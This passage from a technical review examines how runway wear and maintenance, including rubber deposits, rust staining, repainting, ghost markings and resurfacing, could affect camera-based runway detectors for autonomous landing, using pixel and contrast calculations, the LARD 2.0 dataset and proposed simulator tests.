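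People on approach could therefore barely see a threefold difference in retroreflectivity. According to the US federal specification for beads, the extra light that beads return is apparent only to an observer whose line of sight is close to the path of the light, which may explain the result. Most observers at both airports also said that at night they look at the runway lights instead of the markings, and that they had to concentrate to judge the paint at all. Newark's retroreflectivity figures do not measure how much harder a runway becomes to see from the air.

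The Savannah observers found the markings visible and conspicuous from an average of 3.9 miles before the threshold. They took the distance from equipment that normally displays nautical miles, so it was probably about 7.2 km, somewhat beyond the 6 km at which the operational design domain for *LARD 2.0* begins. But the markings were at most a few months old, and the observers were humans who knew what to look for. No comparable test used worn or rubber-covered paint.

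### How rubber builds up and comes off

An aircraft's wheels are not turning when they touch the runway, so the tyres skid until the pavement spins them up. Friction heats the tread and smears rubber over the pavement and paint. The amount of rubber left behind depends on the aircraft's weight, the number of wheels, the climate, and the runway's length and material. In *Evaluation of Alternative Pavement Marking Materials*, Bagot (1995) tested five marking materials at three US airports and found that rubber stuck less to markings containing silica or glass beads. Beads may therefore help a daytime camera by keeping the paint cleaner.

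Airports remove rubber because it makes wet runways slippery. The FAA's 1997 circular on skid resistance suggests how often to remove it, based on the number of jets that land on each runway end.

| Jet landings a day on one runway end | Suggested interval between removals | Most landings in one interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | 2 years | About 11,000 |
| 16 to 30 | 1 year | About 11,000 |
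| 31 to 90 | 6 months | About 16,000 |
| 91 to 150 | 4 months | About 18,000 |
| 151 to 210 | 3 months | About 19,000 |
| More than 210 | 2 months | No upper limit |

If wide-body aircraft make up more than 20% of the landings, the airport should use the next busier row. The last column is the highest daily figure in each row multiplied by the length of the interval, and it varies much less than the intervals do. Rubber could therefore reach a broadly similar state over two years at a quiet airport and over three months at a busy one. Six months of test images might include one gradual build-up at the quiet airport and two complete cycles at the busy one. The two ends of a runway can also be at different stages, because the circular treats each end separately.

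The circular describes four ways to remove rubber: high-pressure water, chemicals, abrasive particles thrown at high speed, and grinding. It recommends the same methods for stripping paint, so whether a marking survives a cleaning depends on the settings and the operator's skill. Chemicals can damage painted areas if crews leave them on too long. Grinding would remove any marking in its path, because it takes off 3.2 to 4.8 mm of the surface, while the paint in the Atlantic City and Savannah tests was about 0.36 mm thick when wet.

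The FAA warns that nobody can judge by eye whether rubber removal has worked, and recommends that airports base contractors' pay on friction tests. An airport may therefore have good records of the touchdown zone's friction before and after cleaning, but no record of its appearance.

### Rust and yellowing

Iron in the stone and sand of an asphalt runway can rust and stain the paint above it yellowish brown. Baumann and Gorham (2020) studied this staining at Laconia Municipal Airport in New Hampshire for *Airport Pavement Paint Study*. Contractors painted new edge stripes on Runway 8-26 in September 2017, using different paints in different areas. Over the next two years, the researchers compared the stripes with clean control samples and counted the rust spots that came up from below.

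A stain-resistant additive made the white paint last longer, and paint on seal-coated pavement discoloured less. Sealing an old runway could therefore raise the contrast of its markings in two ways, by darkening the asphalt and by keeping the paint whiter. Repainting hides the stains but does not remove the iron that causes them, so they can return.

The airport is concerned because white markings identify a runway and yellow ones a taxiway. A network that uses colour images could in principle learn the same distinction, and rust would make the two colours harder to tell apart. Sunlight can also yellow some products; both epoxies in Bagot's tests yellowed after long exposure to ultraviolet light. The white paints at Newark and Atlantic City mostly stayed white for a year, so yellowing seems to depend more on the local stone and the choice of material than on age.

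### Repainting and ghost markings

Markings on a busy runway go through a repeating cycle. New paint collects rubber, cleaning restores some of its brightness but removes some of the beads and perhaps some of the paint, and after several rounds the airport repaints. According to Bagot's cost comparison, some parts of an airport needed new paint several times a year in the 1990s. He estimated that tougher materials, with silica or beads, could reduce repainting to once every couple of years. Epoxies and resins outlasted waterborne paint where snowploughs were common, particularly on concrete.

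A runway's markings are rarely all at the same point in this cycle. An airport might clean the touchdown zone in March, repaint only the centreline in May and leave the side stripes until the following year. In an image from June, the centreline would be fresh, the aiming point clean but thin, and the side stripes old, so "repainted in May" would be a poor description of that runway in a validation record.

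Removed paint can also leave a visible ghost marking. Waterblasting or grinding changes the pavement's texture, and asphalt that spent years under paint has aged differently from the asphalt around it. The ghost may be lighter or darker than its surroundings, and its appearance can change with the angle of the sun. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Field Evaluation of Pavement Marking Removal Methods* describes a trial of grinding, waterblasting and a combination of the two on two kinds of new asphalt at a Williston Airport test track. The trial also includes two dark asphalt coatings for hiding the ghosts, one of them a fog seal. Such a coating might hide the old shape but add a dark block with straight edges.

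The position of ghost markings matters more than their number. When an airport moves its threshold stripes 3 m closer to the threshold to meet the current FAA rule, the new stripes cover all but the last 3 m of the old ones. Any ghost is at the far end of the stripes, away from the two near corners that *LARD 2.0* uses as runway corners. Moving the threshold itself further down the runway is riskier because the old stripes then lie entirely in front of the new ones. If crews remove the old stripes badly, an approaching camera could see a faint second set of corners before the real ones.

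## What reaches the camera: calculations of size, contrast and position error

A ghost marking, a patch or a fresh stripe can affect a landing system only if it shows up in the image. How much of it shows up depends largely on geometry, which is easy to calculate for a particular camera. For example, the virtual camera used for *LARD 2.0* produces images that are 1,024 pixels square and cover 60 degrees in each direction. Bougacha and colleagues chose that image size so that a runway would still be recognisable from 6,000 m.

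### From metres to pixels

The simplest model is an ideal pinhole camera, in which all the light passes through a single point. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, apply it to runway images. The rays form two similar triangles, one on each side of the pinhole, so an object's width in the image divided by the focal length equals its real width divided by its distance. Half the image (512 pixels) covers half the view (30 degrees), which makes the focal length 512 ÷ tan 30°, or 887 pixels. The formula is therefore:

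pixels = 887 × width ÷ distance

A 45 m runway is 6.7 pixels wide from 6,000 m away and 142 pixels wide from 280 m, the two ends of the approach that *LARD 2.0* covers. These widths apply near the middle of the image. On the outer part of the approach, the camera may point up to 24 degrees away from the runway's heading, which can stretch the runway's width in the image by about 20%.

Lengths along the runway shrink much more, because the camera looks along the surface instead of down on it. If the ground is flat and the camera is level at height h, a point at distance d appears 887 × h ÷ d pixels below the horizon. A stretch of runway between distances d₁ and d₂ is therefore this tall in the image:

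pixels = 887 × h × (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

*LARD 2.0* measures the approach angle from a point 305 m past the threshold, so an aircraft on a 3-degree path is 330 m above the runway at 6,000 m before the threshold and 31 m above it at 280 m. The table gives width × height in pixels for a runway 3,000 m long with standard US markings and grooves.

| Feature | 6,000 m | 3,000 m | 1,000 m | 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
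| Whole runway | 6.7 × 16 | 13 × 26 | 40 × 46 | 142 × 89 |
| One threshold stripe | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 1.5 × 2.6 | 5.4 × 13 |
| One aiming point block | 1.3 × 0.3 | 2.4 × 0.6 | 6.2 × 1.6 | 14 × 3.3 |
| Side stripe (width only) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Black border (width only) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Groove spacing (height only) | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The runway's height in the image depends strongly on the approach angle. Bougacha and colleagues allow angles from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, and over that range the height at 6,000 m varies from about 10 to 28 pixels.

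To separate a row of stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels across each stripe and the gap beside it. Threshold stripes repeat every 3.5 m, so this camera can't separate them until it is within about 1,550 m. Slightly further out, a sharp lens could produce a false pattern of broader stripes, the same effect that makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television.

Other cameras would resolve much finer detail. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels, which gives a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. It could in principle distinguish the individual threshold stripes from nearly 13 km away. The change from repainting a threshold might therefore be invisible to one camera and obvious to another at the same distance, so tests of one camera's sensitivity to repainting may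 not apply to the other.

### Grooves, borders and rubber

Grooves run across the runway, so their 38 mm spacing lies along its length, the direction that foreshortening compresses. Even at 280 m, a single row of pixels covers roughly 75 grooves. The longer lens would not come close to resolving them either. Grooves can affect the image only by changing the pavement's average brightness, how fast it dries and how much rubber it holds.

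The black borders around markings are also too thin to fill a pixel anywhere on this approach. At close range, they darken the pixels at the edge of each stripe. From further away, they blend with the paint and pavement, making the threshold markings as a whole look slightly darker than they would without borders. On pale concrete, this slightly reduces the contrast that the borders are meant to increase.

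Rubber is different because it covers a large area. From 3,000 m away, a deposit 600 m long and 20 m wide that begins where the approach path meets the runway would be about 6 pixels wide and 8 tall, and would cover some 40 pixels. The deposit's length and width are assumed, and real deposits have soft edges. From the same place, one threshold stripe is 0.6 pixels by 0.9, and the whole block of stripes covers about 12 pixels. At that distance, removing the rubber could change more of the image than repainting the threshold.

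Rubber removal would not necessarily affect a runway detector more. A trained network might ignore the dark patch and rely on the runway's two long edges, or it might have learned to rely on a patch near the closer end. Pixel counts can rule out details that a camera doesn't record, but only tests on the network can show which of the remaining details it uses.

### How strongly markings stand out

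The contrast between a marking and the surface around it is:

contrast = (marking − background) ÷ (marking + background)

Both values are reflectances. A result of 0 means the two are equally bright, and a negative result means the marking is darker.

The table uses the average of 0.71 for new white runway markings and the averages for new and old road surfaces. For worn paint it uses 0.29, the lowest reading in the range that Cyrus proposed to accept. For rubber it uses 0.05, an assumption based on the similar figure that Herold and Roberts measured for crack filling.

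| Background | Reflectance | Contrast, fresh paint | Contrast, worn paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| New asphalt | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Old asphalt | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Old concrete | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| New concrete | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

Resurfacing and repainting an old asphalt runway with badly worn markings would raise the markings' contrast from 0.29 to 0.78. The new asphalt alone, with the paint still as worn, would account for about half of that rise, but airports have to repaint after resurfacing. On new concrete, the condition of the paint determines whether a marking is visible at all without its border.

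These figures are rough. The pavement averages include infrared light, where the reflectance of old asphalt rises most, so a normal camera would probably record somewhat more contrast on old asphalt than the table shows.

The top row describes clean paint surrounded by rubber, which is unusual because tyres usually leave rubber on the paint as well as the pavement. If rubber covers 80% of the paint and 80% of the old asphalt beside it, their reflectances fall to about 0.18 and 0.07. The contrast is still 0.43, but the difference in reflectance has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.11, so glare or sensor noise can hide the marking more easily. At 95% coverage, the contrast falls to 0.20.

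Distance also weakens contrast, because a pixel that covers both paint and pavement records a mixture of the two. From 6,000 m, the threshold markings are about six pixels wide and 0.4 pixels tall, and half of that area is bare pavement. If the markings fall within a single row of pixels, paint makes up about 18% of each pixel. Fresh paint would more than double the brightness of those pixels on new asphalt, but raise it by only a quarter on new concrete.

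With so little paint to detect, the detector may depend more on the contrast between pavement and grass. If the grass reflects 0.10 of visible light, another assumed value, old asphalt is brighter than the grass, with a contrast of 0.23, while new asphalt is slightly darker, at −0.05. On these figures, resurfacing would make the markings much clearer but the runway's edge almost invisible in a greyscale image. A colour camera could still distinguish green grass from black asphalt, and dry grass would be paler, which would make the edge easier to see.

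### Exposure, haze and water

Automatic exposure multiplies the brightness of everything in the image by the same factor, so contrast stays the same unless something becomes too bright for the sensor to record. The runway fills less than 0.01% of the image at 6,000 m and about 0.7% at 280 m, so a camera that sets its exposure from the whole image will hardly react to a new runway surface, and new asphalt will look darker.

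A camera that sets its exposure from the runway alone might instead keep the pavement at a fifth of the maximum brightness. On old asphalt, fresh paint is then recorded at 89% of the maximum. On new asphalt, the camera raises the exposure by almost 80% to keep the pavement at the same level. The paint then exceeds the maximum the camera can record, which lowers the recorded contrast from 0.78 to 0.67. Most cameras also brighten dark tones before they save an image. A typical adjustment (a gamma of 2.2) reduces contrasts of 0.63 and 0.78 to about 0.33 and 0.44. A network therefore receives different values from two cameras that view the same paint.

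Haze blocks some of the light from the runway and scatters other light into the camera. If it halves the light from the surface and adds the equivalent of 0.15 to every reflectance, the contrast of fresh paint on new asphalt falls from 0.78 to 0.44, and that of worn paint on old asphalt from 0.29 to 0.12. Weak markings lose a larger share of their contrast. The effect grows with distance, so it is worst where the runway has the fewest pixels.

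Rain can raise or lower the contrast of markings. If damp darkened new concrete from a reflectance of 0.30 to 0.15 while the paint stayed the same, the contrast of fresh markings would rise from 0.41 to 0.65. Standing water lowers contrast. By the standard equations for reflection, a smooth film of water seen at 3 degrees reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it from the sky beyond the runway, so paint and pavement under the same film would both look mostly like sky.

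### When the network marks the wrong edges

The pixel formula also works backwards. If the system knows the runway's width, it can calculate the distance:

distance = 887 × stored width ÷ width in pixels

A one-pixel error in the measured width changes the estimated distance by about 25 m at 1,000 m and roughly 900 m at 6,000 m.

Marking the wrong edges causes a larger error. Suppose that a 45 m runway has a 7.5 m paved shoulder on each side, and that the network marks the outer edges of the shoulders. From 1,000 m, those edges are 53 pixels apart. The system still uses a width of 45 m, so it calculates a distance of 750 m, which is 250 m too short.

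This example is hypothetical, but pilots have mistaken shoulders for usable runway. The FAA provides an optional pattern of slanted yellow stripes for shoulders where this has happened or is likely to. The stripes are 0.9 m wide, too narrow for this camera to show clearly from 1,000 m.

Resurfacing could make the mistake more or less likely. If the airport repaves only the runway, the contrast between the new asphalt and the older, paler shoulders is about 0.28, which marks the true edge. If it repaves the shoulders too, only the side stripe separates them from the runway, and that stripe is less than a pixel wide from 1,000 m.

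A milder version of the error occurs when the stored corners are those of the pavement but the network marks the corners of the paint. The threshold stripes span 42 m of a standard 45.7 m runway, so a true distance of 1,000 m is estimated as about 1,087 m. By comparison, repainting the stripes 3 m out of place moves them about one pixel in the image, even at 280 m.

Real systems use all four corners, so they may be able to detect an error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a check that calculates the aircraft's position from the detected corners, predicts where the corners should appear from that position, and rejects the detection if the two sets of corners differ too much. In the shoulder example the two sets do differ, because the runway looks a third too wide but its length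 is right.

With the *LARD 2.0* camera, however, the disagreement is small. For a runway 3,000 m long, the best fit puts the aircraft about 750 m from the threshold and 48 m up, instead of 1,000 m and 68 m, and leaves the two far corners only about 1.3 pixels out of place. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume ordinary errors of about one pixel and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. With those settings, the check rejects a detection only if the squared errors total at least 23, and here they total about 3.5. With the sharper camera, the far corners would be about 11 pixels out and the check would easily catch the mistake.

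Using lines instead of corners would not remove the problem. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, trained a network to predict the angles of runway lines and the point where they converge, and Fritsch and colleagues also trained theirs to predict lines. When the camera is above the centreline, the slope of a runway edge in the image depends on half the runway's width divided by the camera's height. If the detected edge is actually the outer edge of the shoulder, a true height of 68 m is calculated as 51 m.

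Beyer Bruvik and colleagues list a misidentified runway edge among the faults a landing system must guard against. But when their method has four corners and must also work out the aircraft's orientation, it can monitor for a fault in only one corner at a time. One misidentified edge shifts two corners, and misidentified shoulders on both sides shift all four. The method also treats faults in different corners as independent. In their example, each has a probability of one in 10,000, which would make four simultaneous faults almost impossible. Maintenance doesn't fit that assumption, because one paving job can change the surface around every corner. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often such faults occur.

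The method's main output is a protection level, an upper limit on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a monitored fault goes unnoticed. If this limit exceeds what is safe for the operation, the system reports that it is unavailable. In simulation, the limit for distance along the approach is over 700 m at 2 km from the runway, and under 140 m if other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation. The limit is directly proportional to the error in locating the runway corners, so if faded paint doubled that error, the limit would double. A maintenance change could therefore make the system unavailable more often even if none of its position estimates were wrong.

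At 1 km, increasing the number of keypoints from four to twenty lowers the limit on distance error from over 400 m to about 32 m. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues suggest threshold markings as one source of extra measurements, but those markings wear together and all change when crews repaint the threshold.

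## Experiments with simulated and satellite images of runways

Simulators are well suited to testing whether a detector relies on the pavement, the paint or the grass beside them, because a researcher can repeat an approach and change only one of them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the runway's surface. The closest studies changed the airport or the rendering software, so many other things changed along with the surface.

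### A detector trained on one airport

In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021), Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues looked for the conditions that most need to vary in a training set. They used X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator, and took camera positions from the signals that airliners broadcast as they approached Lisbon in January 2021. Each training set had 8,000 images, all showing Lisbon at 2 p.m. under a clear sky, from an aircraft with its wings level and its nose aligned with the runway.

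The team then tested two detectors trained this way on new images that changed one factor at a time.

| Factor changed | Range | Effect on AP |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 06:30 to 19:00 | Smaller, mostly for distant runways |
| Cloud | X-Plane's categories 0 to 5 | Smaller, mostly for distant runways |
| Roll | 7 degrees either way | Smaller, mostly at close range |
| Pitch | 0 to 10 degrees up | Smaller, mostly at close range |
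| Yaw | 20 degrees either way | Smaller, mostly at close range |
| Airport | Paris-Orly | Dramatic drop |
| Airport | Hamad International, Doha | Down to a fraction of the Lisbon score |

Location clearly mattered most, but changing the location changes many things at once. Lisbon and Doha's Hamad airport differ in pavement, paint, taxiways, buildings and ground colour. Lindén and colleagues thought that Lisbon looked more like Orly than like Hamad, which fits the order of the scores, but comparing three airports can't separate the effect of a runway's surface from that of its setting. The surfaces may have contributed little, because X-Plane draws runways with its own textures instead of showing each airport's real pavement.

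Cloud and time of day had milder effects, but this is only slight evidence that a detector would cope with new asphalt. Both change the light on the whole scene and leave the contrast between runway and grass roughly the same, while resurfacing darkens only the runway. Rain would have been a more useful test, since water changes the look of the pavement itself, but the team had to drop it because the simulator did not render the textures correctly.

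Lindén and colleagues also used ten real videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta Airport. They repeatedly trained a detector on seven videos, used two to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining one. The average AP was 78.5 out of 100 with real images alone and 79.5 when the detector trained on simulated images first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The detector had always trained on images of the test runway, and the researchers expected simulated images to help more at an unfamiliar one. A resurfaced runway falls somewhere between those cases because only its surface is unfamiliar.

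Their method could have tested the effect of pavement with just one more test set, showing the Lisbon runway from the same positions but with a different surface.

### Five versions of each runway

*LARD 2.0* offers a much broader comparison because its images come from five sources. Three are virtual globes, which show satellite or aerial photographs of the real pavement, and two are flight simulators, which show computer-drawn runways. Bougacha and colleagues planned thirty images per source for each of about 980 runways, apparently counting the two landing directions separately. The version they presented in 2025 contained 115,259 images after cleaning.

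| Source | What it shows | Images kept | Share of the 29,400 planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Studio | Photographs with 3D buildings and other objects | 22,762 | 77% |
| ArcGIS | Photographs laid over terrain | 21,863 | 74% |
| Bing Maps | Photographs laid over terrain | 18,125 | 62% |
| Microsoft Flight Simulator | Drawn runways | 26,959 | 92% |
| X-Plane | Drawn runways | 25,550 | 87% |

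The team trained eleven YOLO detectors with the same design and settings but different training images. Five used images from one source each, five used images from four of the five sources, and one used images from all five. The team then tested every detector on images from each source, using airports excluded from training.

| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| All five sources | Best average score |
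| Any four sources | Close to the best, including on the missing source |
| Google Earth Studio only | Best of the single-source detectors |
| ArcGIS only, or Bing Maps only | Reasonably good on each other, weaker on 3D scenes |
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane, poor on everything else |

The researchers attribute the X-Plane detector's failure to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures. If they are right, the look of the surface can determine whether a detector works, and one trained only on images of old asphalt may fail on other surfaces. But X-Plane also differs from the other sources in its lighting, scenery and rendering. Nobody has put an X-Plane runway into a Google Earth scene to find out which difference caused the failure.

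The results for the detectors trained on four sources are more encouraging. Each lost fairly little performance when tested on an unfamiliar style of image at an unfamiliar airport. This is harder than coping with resurfacing in that the surroundings change too. But it may also be easier in one way, because a new style of image doesn't necessarily include the change that new asphalt can cause, when a runway slightly paler than the grass becomes slightly darker than it.

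The scoring threshold also affects what such experiments can detect. Another *LARD 2.0* detector, tested on 53,610 runways inside the operational design domain (ODD), had an mAP of 0.97 when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but only 0.81 when it needed 0.75. At 6,000 m, where a 45 m runway is only 6.7 pixels wide, a correctly sized box placed one pixel too far left has an IoU of 0.74, so it counts as correct only at the lower threshold. If new asphalt blurred the boundary with the grass and shifted distant boxes by a pixel, the score at the 0.5 threshold might not change.

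The same experiment also tested an extended ODD, which covered runways seen from angles or distances between one and two times the normal limits. A detector trained without such views found 4,632 of 8,178 of these runways (57%), while a second detector trained with them found 7,808 (95%). On runways inside the normal limits, the second detector had a lower mAP, 0.63 compared with 0.70, because that score counted its extra detections as false alarms. Adding worn or newly paved runways to the training images might help in a similar way, although a change in surface is very different from a change in viewing angle.

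### What the cleaning removed

The operational design domain for *LARD 2.0* requires a piano (the painted stripes at the runway threshold), so the researchers had to exclude runways without a usable one. They collected about 12,000 pictures, each centred on a piano, and labelled roughly 3,400 by hand as valid or invalid. They trained an image classifier on those labels and used it to filter the collection, which left 8,000 valid pictures. The rejects included runways with missing or badly degraded markings.

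Wear probably accounts for only part of the rejected third, since a classifier meant to remove inoperable runways would presumably also reject closed runways and poor photographs. The counts for each source are consistent with this: the finished dataset contains 89% of the images planned for the two simulators but only 71% of those planned for the three globes. Removing images with worn paint would produce such a gap, because simulators usually draw markings in good condition, but so would removing blurred photographs.

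A high score on *LARD 2.0* applies to runways whose markings passed the classifier. The operational design domain (ODD) gives no measurable limit on how worn a piano (the threshold stripes) can be, so in practice the cutoff depends on the classifier. An airport inspector can't apply that cutoff. A figure such as the minimum of half the paint, which Cyrus proposed for markings in general, would be easier to check.

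Renewed markings cause a different problem. Bougacha and colleagues found that the sources give different positions for the same runway, so they built a separate set of corner coordinates for each source. Their piano detector finds the pixel positions of the two lower corners. The software converts these to latitude and longitude using the known position of the piano's centre and the image generator's settings.

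This calibration corrects the errors in the open database, including the larger ones at re-marked runways, but each set of coordinates then matches a particular image. If the virtual globe replaces that image after the runway is re-marked, the calibration has to be repeated. Worn paint could also distort the result: if the outermost stripe were too faded for the piano detector to include, the calculated corner would move one stripe spacing, or 3.5 m on a standard US runway, towards the centreline. A network trained on that label would learn the wrong corner, and a test using the same label would not reveal the mistake.

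### Photographs from different dates

The three virtual globes may use photographs of the same runway taken at different times, such as before and after a resurfacing. If so, *LARD 2.0* would contain evidence of maintenance, though not by design. To use that evidence, a researcher would need to know when each photograph was taken.

Bougacha and colleagues' example scenario file, for runway 14R at Toulouse, contains the date and time June 1, 2020, at 10:00. This appears to set the clock in the generated scene, which would control the sun's position. The file does not record when the underlying photograph was taken, so a difference in scores between two globes could come from the pavement's age or from how each globe processes its images.

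With capture dates, the two causes would be fairly easy to separate. ArcGIS and Bing Maps make a good pair because both lay flat photographs over terrain, and detectors trained on one do reasonably well on the other. A researcher would pick out the runways that were resurfaced between the two photographs and calculate:

effect of resurfacing = change in score at resurfaced runways − change in score at unchanged runways

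Suppose a detector finds 96% of the resurfaced runways in the older photographs and 89% in the newer ones, while its rate at unchanged runways falls from 96% to 94%. Of the 7-point drop at resurfaced runways, 2 points would then probably come from the change of globe and the other 5 from the new surface. If airports resurface every 15 years and the photographs are three years apart, about a fifth of the runways would have a new surface in the newer photographs, which could be enough for a useful estimate in a dataset of this size.

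### Which parts of an image a detector uses

Valentin and colleagues sorted a keypoint network's internal signals into "content" and "style" to find out what the network relies on. A more common tool is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Researchers have applied the explanation method BE-LIME to runway detectors trained on *LARD*.

Heat maps can mislead, especially with runways. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared several heat-map methods with an edge detector, a simple filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. A runway's outline is often one of the sharpest edges in the picture, and engineers hope their runway detector uses it, so they could mistake a map that merely traced edges for evidence that it does. New asphalt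 would change such a map even if the runway detector ignored the pavement.

Testers can check a heat map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the map stays much the same, it does not depend on anything the network learned. *ODAM* (2023) describes a method that produces a separate map for each detected object, and reports that these maps pass the check because both the detections and the maps became completely wrong with random weights. The method is therefore a reasonable choice for an airport with parallel runways, where a tester would want to examine the resurfaced runway on its own.

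Pavement texture can interfere with a network that is meant to rely on painted markings. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell runways from taxiways in real images from aircraft cameras. They expected the colour of the lines, white or yellow, to make this fairly easy. They started with 500 images, which included worn markings, and the network kept making mistakes that they traced to similar textures in the surrounding pavement. A larger and more varied set of images helped, but very similar textures still caused errors, so the team cropped the images to the markings. They did not vary texture on its own, and telling runways from taxiways is more prone to confusion than finding a runway from the air.

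A heat map could show that the touchdown zone affected a detection, but not whether the detector would still find the runway after a crew had removed the rubber. Testing that requires editing the rubber out of the image and running the detector again.

### A test that changes only the surface

Microsoft Flight Simulator 2024 already has several of the controls for such a test. *Runway XML Properties*, Microsoft's reference for people who build airports in the simulator, lists settings that correspond to real maintenance.

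| Setting | Change it could imitate |
|---|---|
| Surface material | Concrete covered with asphalt |
| Red, green, blue and alpha values for the runway's colour | Asphalt paling, or new asphalt |
| Separate switches for edge lines, threshold stripes, centreline, number and touchdown marks | Total loss of one kind of marking |
| Distance of the markings from the runway's end | Stripes repainted 3 m from their old position |
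| Pavement beyond the edge lines | A paved shoulder |

The list of settings has no option for rubber, patches or half-worn paint, so a tester would have to add those with custom surface images. Some settings also have side effects. For example, turning on the precision markings also turns on a yellow light at the end of the runway, so the tester should keep that setting the same throughout.

The colour values need calibration too. With a typical gamma of 2.2 and a scale where 255 is a perfectly white surface, reflectances of 0.16 for old asphalt and 0.09 for new asphalt become grey levels of about 111 and 85. The simulator's lighting will change those numbers, so the safest approach is to measure the contrast in the finished image and adjust the settings until it matches that of the intended surface.

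A good design would show each view with every combination of old or new asphalt, worn or fresh paint, and rubber present or absent, which makes eight versions. With 20 runways and 30 camera positions for each, that comes to 4,800 images, about 4% of the number in *LARD 2.0*.

Testing each change alone would take fewer images, but the combined effect of two changes isn't the sum of their separate effects. With the reflectances used earlier, new asphalt raises the contrast of worn markings by 0.24, and fresh paint on old asphalt raises it by 0.34. Together they raise it by 0.49, less than the sum of 0.58. A detector's response could differ even more from the sum, particularly if the new asphalt hides the runway's edge while the new paint makes the threshold clearer.

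Two controls would help interpret the results. Rendering the same unchanged view twice would show how much the output varies by itself. Darkening a patch of grass as large as the runway would show whether the detector reacts to new asphalt in particular or to any large dark area.

The main advantage of this design is that every image has an exact counterpart. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 570 of 600 views with the old surface and in 555 with the new one. If the two sets of images were unrelated, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With paired images, the tester can see which views had different results. If the detector lost 20 runways and gained 5, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

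That calculation treats the 600 views as independent, but the 30 views of each runway share the same surface and surroundings. The tester should therefore check whether the losses occur at many of the 20 runways or only one or two. Recording the detector's confidence, the overlap of its boxes and the position of each corner would also reveal smaller changes that don't make it miss a runway.

Most of the other parts exist. The detectors from *LARD 2.0* are public, and its scenario files can reproduce the same camera positions in Flight Simulator. *Methods and Results*, from a Carnegie Mellon University student project, describes a plug-in that flies automated landings in X-Plane 12 under randomised conditions. A similar tool could keep the conditions fixed and change only the runway.

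Realism is the main obstacle. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) notes that detectors trained only on simulated images usually do worse on real ones, and the X-Plane results in *LARD 2.0* show that even switching between artificial sources can hurt detection. A detector might fail on simulated new asphalt but handle real new asphalt well, or the reverse. To guard against this, the tester could make the same edits to photographs from a virtual globe, leaving the real grass, taxiways and buildings unchanged. If the detector missed the same runways in both sets of images, the simulator's artwork would be unlikely to be the cause.

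## Tests on real landing footage

Real landing footage shows real pavement, paint and rubber, so a detector's score on it doesn't depend on how accurately a simulator draws them. But isolating the effect of maintenance requires footage of the same runway before and after the work, which none of the main studies of real images appears to include.

| Study | Real images | Places | Filming period |
|---|---|---|---|
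| Balduzzi and colleagues, development data | Over 200,000 | 14 airports in Europe and the US | Not stated |
| Balduzzi and colleagues, flight tests | Video of 18 approaches | 4 runways at 2 Florida airports | One day, March 31, 2021 |
| Ducoffe and colleagues, first release | 103 | 38 runways at 36 airports | Not stated |
| *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* | 1,400 | 27 US airports | Not stated |
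| Fritsch and colleagues | 8,125 | 115 airports | Not stated |

The newest of these collections covers the most airports. Fritsch and colleagues, at Airbus and two German research institutions, used 308 approaches, by day and night and in varied weather. This averages fewer than three approaches per airport, with about 26 images from each. A study of resurfacing would need repeated visits to the same runways over several years. The images come from a larger private collection, which may include such repeat visits.

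Klushyn and colleagues found that their network's uncertainty estimates were especially well calibrated on landing images, which they attributed partly to how little the runways varied in appearance. If so, the estimates may be less reliable on a runway that looks different from the rest.

The real footage in *LARD*, first released in 2023, came from landing videos on the web. Ducoffe and colleagues got permission to use the videos and marked the runway corners by hand in an average of fewer than three images per runway. The videos lacked camera details and aircraft positions, so the researchers used the time left before landing as a rough substitute for distance. The collection has since grown to about 1,800 real images. Five of the original runways also appear in the simulated training images, but any difference between a detector's scores on the simulated and real images would combine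 the effects of changes in the runway with those of switching image type.

Web videos could still provide cheap evidence of how a runway's appearance changes. A researcher could look for landings filmed before and after a known resurfacing date. The cameras would probably differ, so the researcher would need unchanged runways for comparison, as with the virtual globes.

Recent demonstration flights by autonomous aircraft don't by themselves show how well a camera recognised the runway, because such aircraft can also navigate by satellite. *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) reported that an aircraft landed at the Wisconsin air show under the control of an autonomy system from the company Merlin. *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (AirPro News, 2026) described a 3,199-mile flight from California to North Carolina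 in which the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

### Day and night at the same airports

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, by Chigot and colleagues at Airbus and ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace university, has the clearest measurement of how a change in appearance affects runway detection in real images. An aircraft with cameras photographed runways at 27 US airports as it landed. The team trained detectors on 1,000 daytime images from 19 of the airports and tested them on 200 daytime and 200 night images from the other eight. They also used X-Plane 12 to make 10,000 simulated images of 199 airports. All of these were daytime images in one experiment, and half were night images in another.

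| Training images | AP by day | AP at night |
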